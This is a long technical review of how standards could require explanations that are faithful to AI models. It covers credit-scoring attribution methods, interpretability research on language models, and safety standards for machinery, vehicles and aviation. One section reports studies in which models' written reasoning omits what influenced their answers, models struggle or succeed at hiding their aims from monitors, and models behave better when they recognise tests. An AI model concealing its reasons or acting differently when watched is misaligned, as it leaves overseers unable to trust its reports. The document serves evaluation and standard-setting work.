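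Some of that guidance also fits badly with the Court's ruling. ISO/IEC allow an explanation to express either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which is sufficient to support the decision but need not have affected it. Suppose the lender's real model refused someone because of her postcode, but her debts alone would also have been a sufficient reason to refuse her. A letter that mentioned only the debts would be a justification and would therefore count as an explanation under the specification, but it would not describe the principles "actually applied".

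The specification also allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is sensible when a company is choosing between true statements, such as the ones about debt and income, but it would be a mistake to treat it as permission to leave out the postcode.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, covers what to disclose. CEN-CENELEC adopted the same text in Europe as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). The standard's taxonomy has four parts: the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets. The entries include uses the developer advises against, the algorithm, the origin of the data and the treatment of data labellers. A company can document each part separately, so the loan-scoring firm could refer to the documentation of a general-purpose model it had built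 into its product and add its own section on lending.

Only the opening chapters and the table of contents are public. They describe the entries as useful in at least some cases but not necessarily applicable to every system, and they let an organisation weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. A provider that left out an inconvenient entry could probably justify the omission from the text. The taxonomy would have more force if someone other than the provider chose the entries. A lender, for example, could write 20 of them into its contract, and a provider that left any out would clearly have failed to deliver what the contract required.

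The draft European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is likely to be stricter. According to its abstract, the only part public so far, it will contain "requirements, and guidance" for organisations that put AI systems on the market. DIN lists a draft edition dated January 2027. The companion draft on human oversight is further along, and its German consultation at DIN ran until 7 October 2026. Because the transparency draft mainly addresses providers, it will probably help the loan officer more than the refused applicant, whose explanation has to come from the lender.

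A company can clearly fail the requirements of IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for different groups such as users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. For users, level 1 requires accessible information about how the system works, and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

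A tester could check level 3 in a few minutes by looking for the function and trying it. But the standard does not set the level a loan-scoring system needs, so a lender or regulator has to choose one. A system could also reach level 4 with fluent but wrong answers if the tester checked only that it answers.

### Requiring models that people can read

The simplest way to make sure that an explanation matches the model is to use a model that people can read. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that this should be normal practice wherever decisions seriously affect people's lives. An explanation of an opaque model is in effect a second, simpler model, and it must sometimes disagree with the original, because otherwise people could use it instead. Rudin also argues that for tables of meaningful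 data, such as incomes and debts, many models usually perform about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

There is some evidence from lending and criminal justice that interpretable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest on explainable models, with data on about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones it tried. In criminal justice, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues found in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Matching COMPAS is less impressive than it sounds, because COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time.

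Readable models can also reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had given them more intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers could see the asthma term and remove it. A neural network trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

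The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit-scoring datasets in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*. Several methods that combine many models predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the relatively readable method that most lenders used. If an interpretable model were right about 91% of applicants instead of 92%, it would make 9,000 mistakes per 100,000 applicants rather than 8,000, and being able to read the scorecard would do little to make up for the extra 1,000 mistakes.

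The two sets of results are compatible, since logistic regression is not the best readable model possible, and Rudin claims only that a good one usually exists. Finding it can take more skill and effort than training an opaque model. The evidence also comes mostly from data in tables. If the lender wanted a system to read payslips and letters from employers, it would probably need a large language model, and nobody appears to have built a readable equivalent.

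A legal requirement would also have to define "interpretable". According to ISO/IEC, a structure of millions of parameters is usually not intelligible, but they don't specify how few parameters a model must have to be intelligible. A loan officer can easily read a scorecard with three factors but would get little use from one with 300. ISO/IEC do define "simulatability" as people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information provided. A standard could turn this into a test, for example by requiring nine out of ten trained officers to calculate a score correctly within five minutes.

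Rudin suggests banning an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder proposal of hers would require a company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This seems better suited to a horizontal standard, because an auditor can check it and it makes sense even where interpretable models do badly. It would need a rule about who builds the interpretable model for comparison, since a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to build a good interpretable one.

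## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

When a company sells a model that nobody can interpret, a second program usually has to generate the reasons given in a refusal letter. Those reasons can misdescribe how the model works, and the applicant cannot tell from the letter. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness, but their results sometimes conflict.

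### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides one output of a model among its inputs, which researchers call features. It might assign −30 points to an applicant's debts and −20 to her short credit history, and a lender could then list the features with the largest negative numbers as its reasons. LIME, a popular method, feeds the model many slightly altered copies of an application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP, the other popular method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated:

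φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the values of a reference applicant. The formula gives the average change in the score when feature i is switched from the reference applicant's value to the applicant's, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time.

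Take a model with two features, and a reference applicant who scores 480.

| Debts | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 480 |
| Applicant's | Reference | 460 |
| Reference | Applicant's | 470 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 430 |

With two features, each order has a weight of one half:

φ(debts) = ½(460 − 480) + ½(430 − 470) = −30

φ(history) = ½(470 − 480) + ½(430 − 460) = −20

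The two numbers add up to −50, the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. But if she cut her debts to the reference level, her score would rise by 40 points, from 430 to 470. The attribution of 30 is her debts' share of the gap and doesn't predict the effect of reducing them.

The result also depends on the reference, the customer with whom the applicant is compared. In the scorecard from the previous section, the refused applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000, has two years of credit history and scores 444. Compared with a comfortable customer who earns €50,000, owes €10,000 and has four years of history, she loses 40 points for income, 20 for history and 6 for debts. Compared with someone who barely passes, who earns €31,000, owes €7,000 and has two years of history, she loses 15 points for debts and 2 for income. The main reason given for her refusal changes from income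 to debts, although the model and the applicant are the same.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a reference applicant close to the approval line, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused instead of approving. They examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for such letters. The procedure allows a reference near that line, but the Wells Fargo researchers' example used a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

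Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so most software works from a sample, which adds noise. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured this on medical data by explaining one fixed neural network 20 times. With 50 background records per run, the order of importance was unstable for 47 of 435 pairs of features. With 200 records, it was unstable for 18.

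### Removing the features that matter

The most intuitive test is to remove the features that an explanation names and see how much the model's output changes. If it hardly changes, the explanation looks wrong. A tester can also keep only the named features and check that the output stays about the same. Researchers call the first test comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

These two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might start every applicant at a 10% risk of default, add 80 percentage points for a recent missed payment, high debts, or both, and add 5 points for a low income. An applicant with all three problems would have a risk of 95%. Two explanations of that result could each name one reason.

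| Reason named | Risk after removing it | Risk after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 95% | 90% |
| Low income | 90% | 15% |

"Low income" scores higher on the removal test, because removing the missed payment changes nothing while the debts remain. "Missed payment" scores much higher on the keeping test. Most people would probably agree with the keeping test here, but it would be easy to build an example in which that test misleads.

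Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common mathematical form to see where they differ. Some tests check whether removing the named features changes the output, some check whether those features are enough to support the output, and others check whether the attributions predict the size of each change in the output. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because someone first has to decide what the explanation is meant to show about the model. That decision should depend on the explanation's purpose.

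In an example from lending, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Correcting the record of credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed item, but the applicant has no reason to check it. The letter is faithful if "main reasons" means the largest shares of the increase in the score, but not if it means the most useful things to correct.

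Removal has another problem, which researchers have studied mainly on images. A photograph with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's accuracy may collapse for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. New models trained on the blanked images still reached 64%, so most of the collapse came from the original model's unfamiliarity with such images.

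"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposes removing the pixels ranked as most important and retraining the model before measuring how much its accuracy drops. The paper tests 18 ways of estimating importance on three image collections, with five models trained for each version of the data. The basic methods did no better than picking pixels at random, but two methods that combined many noisy estimates did much better.

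Retraining on altered inputs makes them familiar to the model, but the tester then examines a different model from the one that made the decision. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the results also partly reflect the structure of the data, and warns against ranking explanation methods by this test alone. Altering loan data can also create unrealistic inputs. For example, replacing a 19-year-old's credit history with the reference applicant's could produce a 19-year-old with 15 years of borrowing.

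### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, before and after. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps did change.

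They also trained models on shuffled labels. In lending, this would mean randomly reassigning "repaid" and "defaulted" among past borrowers, training a new model and checking that its explanations differ from the original model's. This test suits decision trees, which have no layers of weights to randomise.

The verdict can depend on the task and on how the tester measures similarity. For Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, the maps still showed the outline of a bird after testers randomized much of the network. These maps were similar to the originals when the measure ignored plus and minus signs, but had almost no correlation with them when it included the signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) introduced new tasks for the check, and Guided Backpropagation passed on them.

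A method that fails these checks is a poor choice for explaining a model, but passing them proves little, because an explanation can depend on the model's weights and still give the wrong reasons for the output. There is also less evidence for models that assess loans than for models that classify photographs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compiles the published results of these checks and lists none for LIME or the main versions of SHAP.

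### Comparing near-identical applicants

Two applicants who differ by €10 of income should normally get the same reasons. To test this, a tester picks a radius r around an application x and looks for the largest change in the attributions φ within it:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A small result means the explanation is stable. An explanation that gave debts as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable even if the model had other reasons, so this test is only useful alongside a test of faithfulness. A large result is not always a fault. If the model treats applicants differently above and below an income of €30,000, a faithful explanation should also change at that point.

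### Methods that disagree

Most of the well-known evidence against relying on attributions dates from 2018 to 2022. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features than on criminal justice data with seven features.

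When practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or indicated that they didn't know what to do. A company could therefore try several methods and send the applicant whichever reasons were least embarrassing, without breaking any professional norm.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that they often use different references or different ideas of what it means to remove a feature, and so answer different questions. They want researchers to report these choices in a ten-item checklist. Such a checklist would at least make it harder for a lender to change the choices after seeing the results.

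### What attributions cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more basic limit. Their theorem covers methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference, and if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own effect. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, someone who sees only these attributions cannot be sure of beating random guesses about how the model would respond to a change:

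sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't. For a coin toss, the two add up to exactly 1. The proof constructs models that receive the same attribution but behave differently near the applicant. For example, debts could get −30 in two models, even though paying off a little debt helps the applicant in one and hurts them in the other.

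The theorem is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks per dataset and, for 20 examples each, used attribution methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data but not on images. The theorem does not apply to a plain scorecard, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

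Their alternative is to test the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a fairly smooth model reacts to small changes in any of ten features. Checking a specific statement takes far fewer runs. For "with €6,000 less debt, you would have scored 462", a tester lowers the debt by €6,000 and runs the model once.

The main new result since then is a computer-checked proof by Caraker and colleagues that, when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be true to each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. In a simulation of a lender with 10,000 applications, they trained 25 models that differed only by chance. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

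The disagreement between rankings is less serious than it sounds, because each could be true to its own model, and an explanation that cited "income" would cover both salary and bonus. The problem arises only when features are both correlated and similarly important. On 32,581 real loans from the US company Lending Club, the researchers found no unstable pairs.

Their remedy is to average the attributions of 25 models, which made the top reasons in the simulation completely stable. Averaging is useful for describing how such models behave in general, but it seems a poor basis for a refusal letter. Only one model produced the refusal, and the averaged reasons might include one that barely affected that model's output. A lender required to explain the principles "actually applied" should explain that model and group related features together.

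### Looking inside language models

Attribution only relates a model's inputs to its output. If the lender used a large language model as an agent to read payslips and write recommendations, researchers could also study what happens inside the model.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that match ideas people can name. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise something, such as a harmful request, from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that trigger it.

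A pattern can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers strengthen, weaken or replace the pattern and check whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had identified the state as a step towards naming the capital.

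They also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method traces the steps through a simplified replacement for the model, and this replacement does not always match the original, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here too.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports less encouraging results from trying to detect harmful requests. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than simple probes on the raw activations, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The simple probes worked well, so an assessor might be able to detect a particular kind of request without a full account of how the model works.

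Retraining a language model can also change which words seem to influence its answers. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times with different random seeds and ranked words by how much attention the model gave them. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring words. In one case, "not" and "bad" swapped places in 40% of comparisons. They call the result preliminary, and attention is only a rough guide to what drives an answer.

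### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is another output of the model, and it may leave out what determined the answer. To a loan officer, it looks like the perfect explanation because it is in plain language and takes no extra work to get.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

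Studies of models' internals have also found explanations that don't match how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the model, one path had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

Written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their aims from a monitor when they needed to write out the steps. Refusing a loan because of a postcode takes no complicated steps, so a model could easily do it without writing anything down.

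The hint experiment would also work for the loan agent. A tester could add a line to the file, such as "the branch manager expects a refusal", and compare the recommendations with and without it. If the line changes 40 recommendations and the written reasons mention it in only ten, the reasons are not a reliable record of what influenced the agent. The test covers only the influences that the tester thought to add.

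### Interpretability in safety assessments

Developers have started to use studies of models' internals as safety evidence. Anthropic did this in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a published report on the model's tests. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so researchers suppressed the internal features linked to this recognition. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often.

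The researchers changed a suspected cause and saw an effect, which is better evidence than reading transcripts could provide. The result supports the conclusion that some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. It does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use. The researchers could suppress only the features they had found, and doing so may have disturbed other parts of the model.

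Anthropic's 2026 findings on test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 were similarly limited. They gave assessors a reason to distrust the test results but no way to correct them, because the direction of the effect was unclear.

Findings of this kind are stronger evidence of a problem than of safety. If researchers find a feature for deception and show that it changes an answer, they have found something that needs fixing, but if they find none, their tools may have missed it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* notes that researchers now use attribution methods in larger studies of models' internals, and that finding good benchmarks for interpretability methods is still an open problem.

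### What a standard could require now

The draft European standard on risk management offers a way to decide which tests are ready, although it wasn't written for explanations in particular. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for public enquiry in a version dated May 2026, defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". A note adds that this does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. The draft does not specify who decides when a practice has become generally accepted.

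By that definition, a standard on transparency could reasonably include four requirements:

- **Rerun what-if statements.** The provider changes the input as the letter describes, runs the model and checks that the result matches.
- **Record the choices.** The provider documents the attribution method, the reference applicant, the grouping of features and the version of the model before it produces any letters.
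- **Repeat the explanation.** If the software uses random samples, the provider runs it several times and reports how often the main reasons change.
- **Screen the method.** The provider shows that explanations change when it trains the model on shuffled labels, and treats a pass only as permission to continue.

The case for rerunning what-if statements is the strongest of the four, because it is ordinary software testing with a clear pass mark. The sample sizes given earlier also apply. If 299 randomly chosen letters all pass, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of letters contain a false what-if statement. The screening test is the most doubtful, because its results depend heavily on the task and there is little evidence for loan data.

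It would be premature to require a minimum faithfulness score, because reputable tests rank explanations in opposite orders and a provider could report the one it passes. Software for calculating a score is easy to find. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) took two faithfulness measures from the Quantus library, including one that runs from −1 to 1. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) explained in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the UK's measurement institute included interpretability among the properties it wanted to measure. Before setting a minimum score, a standard would have to specify what a refusal letter claims, for example that correcting the named items would have changed the decision, and then choose the test that checks this claim.

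Studies of language models' internals still count as research under the draft's definition. A provider could include them in its documentation, and a standard could require it to report any problems they reveal, but an assessor should not accept them as proof that a system is safe. A model's written reasoning needs a stricter rule, because companies will be tempted to submit it as the explanation. The standard could forbid a provider from presenting that text to lenders as the reason for a decision until the provider has run something like the hint test on its own agent.

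Even the simplest of these tests needs access to the model, and a lender's contract may not allow the lender to score altered applications. A requirement to rerun what-if statements would therefore work best if it also made the provider give lenders a way to rerun them themselves.

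## Aviation, road vehicles and industrial machinery

Engineers in aviation, car companies and factories had to show that control software was safe long before AI standards existed. They start from a possible accident, such as a press closing on a worker's hand, and work out what each component must do to prevent it. This gives them a reason for each reliability requirement, whereas Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness without explaining how to judge what is appropriate. But the engineers' method relies on a written specification, and nobody can write a complete one for a model that learned from examples.

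### Industrial machinery

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international document on AI in safety functions, which bring a machine into a safe state or keep it there. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical Indian edition. Some older safety standards forbid AI in these functions.

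TR 5469 classifies AI first by how it is used. The examples in the table are for a factory press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera system stops the press when it sees a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A program warns that the camera lens is dirty |
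| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes part of the stopping software |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A scheduler reduces how often people approach the press |
| D | Isolated from the safety function | A camera counts finished parts |

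The other classification is by how well engineers can assess the technology. They can assess Class I technology under existing safety standards. They cannot fully do so for Class II, but developers can find extra methods that reduce the risk enough. Nobody knows of adequate methods for Class III. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code library that runs a neural network may be Class I even if the network itself is Class II or III.

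If a Class III network decides when the press stops, TR 5469 offers the manufacturer no accepted way to show that the press is safe. The manufacturer could instead install a light curtain, a conventional device that stops the press when something breaks a beam, and leave the network to count parts. The network would then be at Level D, where the existing standards are enough for a network of any class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while in use.

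TR 5469 is clearer than the horizontal standards because some designs fail its classification whatever their test results. But the boundary between Classes II and III depends on whether suitable extra methods exist, and the developer makes that judgement first. TR 5469 is also only a technical report, so it sets no requirements that a developer could breach. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, all of which were still drafts in 2025.

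For Class II, the training data takes the place of the missing specification, which makes faults harder to isolate. In conventional software, engineers can usually add a protection against one hazard and test it separately. If they add photographs of gloved hands to a network's training data, they may change how well it recognises bare ones. TR 5469 suggests checking the data against the hazard analysis with four questions, which for the press would be:

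- Do the data include hands inside the press?
- Do the test data cover the reasonable variations, such as gloves, long sleeves and hands holding tools?
- Are there enough varied examples of each?
- Does the result stay the same under changes that a person would consider unimportant, such as slightly dimmer light?

An assessor can check whether the dataset includes examples of gloved hands, while Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives the assessor less to check. The number of examples needed depends on how much the safety function has to reduce the risk, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives no figure.

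In this scheme, engineers who can extract and verify what a model has learned may be able to treat it as Class I and use the existing standards. For models they can't interpret, TR 5469 recommends a documented evaluation of interpretability and describes recording inputs so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. It also warns that a system's explanation of its decisions can be clear and coherent but inaccurate, which is again the problem of faithfulness.

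### Road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in a vehicle's safety-related functions. It leaves hazard analysis to other standards, mainly ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, for example because low sun can dazzle a camera. Carmakers use these standards to set safety goals for the whole vehicle, from which they derive requirements for the AI.

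Suppose the goal is to stop for any pedestrian in the car's path. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and with a slowing rate of 7 m/s² on a dry road, that is about 14 metres. If the camera first has a clear view of the pedestrian at 30 metres, the car can travel another 16 metres before it brakes, which takes about 1.17 seconds. If the computer and brakes need half a second to respond, the detector has the remaining 0.67 seconds. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second will take 13 in that time. On a wet road, where the slowing rate may be only 5 m/s², it will take five.

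The engineers could therefore require the detector to find any pedestrian over one metre tall within five pictures of the pedestrian coming into clear view at 30 metres, on wet or dry city streets in daylight. This specifies the task, the measure and the conditions, but they would still need to set how often the detector may fail, which depends on how serious the accident would be. They also could not treat the five pictures as five independent chances, because all five show the same person, and a dark coat that makes the person hard to detect in one picture may do the same in the others.

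ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on this kind of derivation, which covers refining the description of the inputs, limiting errors in the output and designing thresholds. The numbers in the example come from physics and the design of the car. ISO concedes in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has such varied uses and the technology changes quickly. ISO instead expects carmakers to build a safety argument for each project.

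#### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, which the engineers divide into smaller claims until they can support each one directly. For the car, the top claim might be that it will stop for pedestrians on city streets in daylight. This would depend on at least four others:

- The detector finds pedestrians in time, as shown by tests on streets that were not in the training data.
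- The brakes respond within half a second, as shown by measurements on the vehicle.
- The car does not use this function at night, as shown by tests of the software that switches it off.
- The engineers have considered the important ways in which the system could fail, as shown by the hazard analysis.

The last claim is usually the hardest to support. If nobody considered a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, the car could hit one even if the rest of the argument is sound. An assessor therefore has to look for reasons the top claim might be false, as well as check that each document exists. The table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 includes regular re-evaluation of the argument and data collection from vehicles on the road, so a collision with a cyclist should lead the carmaker to re-evaluate the argument.

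UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also relies on a safety case. It was first published in 2020 and covers the whole vehicle, including maintenance and what happens when there is no human driver to take over. It contains long lists of topics that the safety case has to address, many of which a company can leave out only if it explains why. It sets no minimum performance but requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. The lists make a company less likely to overlook a known hazard, though it may also be less inclined to look for hazards that aren't listed.

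#### Guarding a component that nobody fully understands

When a failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, engineers traditionally rely on a detailed understanding of how the system works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that such an understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. It recommends trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that can detect its mistakes and step in. The safety case can then rest mainly on the simpler systems.

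Their approach works well for the press, because a light curtain doesn't need to recognise a hand. It is harder to apply to a car. A simple program can calculate whether the car has room to stop, but it needs the pedestrian's position, which may be available only from another AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of system to check each other, and dividing the operating conditions into small sets that engineers can assess separately. They accept that the AI components will still need some assurance of their own.

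### Aviation

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, approves aircraft designs before they can enter service. The AI Act applies its high-risk requirements to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends EU aviation law so that those who write aviation rules take these requirements into account. EASA presented its first AI proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 to 15.

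EASA (2026) summarises the documents so far in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) report on the rulemaking. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the schedule for the accompanying industry standard.

| Document | Content | Latest status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance on AI that assists or cooperates with people | Published March 2024 | EASA |
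| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed general rules on trustworthy AI | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; awaiting EASA's responses in September | EASA, Ryan |
| Second proposal | Application of the general rules to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September | Bailey, Ryan |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | EASA |
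| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine-learning components | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE |

None of the rules is final, but manufacturers can already use Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, a guidance document, to plan their evidence. Its core is "learning assurance", which adds steps for data and training to the usual process of writing requirements, building a component and checking it.

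#### A runway detector from hazard to evidence

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses the example of a program that finds the runway in a camera image so that the landing system can calculate the aircraft's position. A manufacturer might ask EASA to approve such a program.

A runway detector could misjudge the runway's position and cause the aircraft to land beside it. Engineers first assess how bad the outcome would be, given the other safeguards on board. If satellite navigation or the pilots would catch the error in time, they might assign the detector to level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. If nothing else would catch it, they would assign it to level A, the strictest.

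They then declare the conditions in which the detector is supposed to work, or its operational design domain. In the published example, the aircraft must be within set limits of distance and angle from the runway, the whole runway must be visible, and there must be only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching, which excludes some airports with parallel runways. Customers can therefore see which conditions the detector doesn't cover, which they couldn't learn from a phrase like "suitable for landing assistance".

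The next step is to write requirements for the detector. For example, the landing system might tolerate a sideways error of 10 metres when the aircraft is three kilometres away. If one pixel of the image covers 1.7 metres at that distance, and nothing else adds to the error, the detector can be wrong by up to five pixels.

The manufacturer also has to show that its data cover the declared conditions. As *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains, EASA wants evidence that there are no gaps affecting safety, and suggests dividing the conditions into small boxes and checking the data in each. Ten distance ranges, five vertical angles and five horizontal angles make 250 boxes. Adding four kinds of light and five kinds of weather makes 5,000. Ten more conditions with three settings each would raise the total to about 295 million,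 and most of the boxes would be empty. The manufacturer then has to argue that some conditions don't interact, or declare a narrower range of conditions.

How the engineers divide the images also matters. The researchers in the published example put all the images of each runway in either the training data or the validation data, for the same reason that developers of a melanoma detector should keep each patient's photographs together.

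After training, engineers verify the model. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's objectives call for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data, tests against each requirement, and evidence that the model is stable throughout the declared conditions, including unusual cases. Researchers have also used formal methods to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Those networks had only five inputs, far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a camera image.

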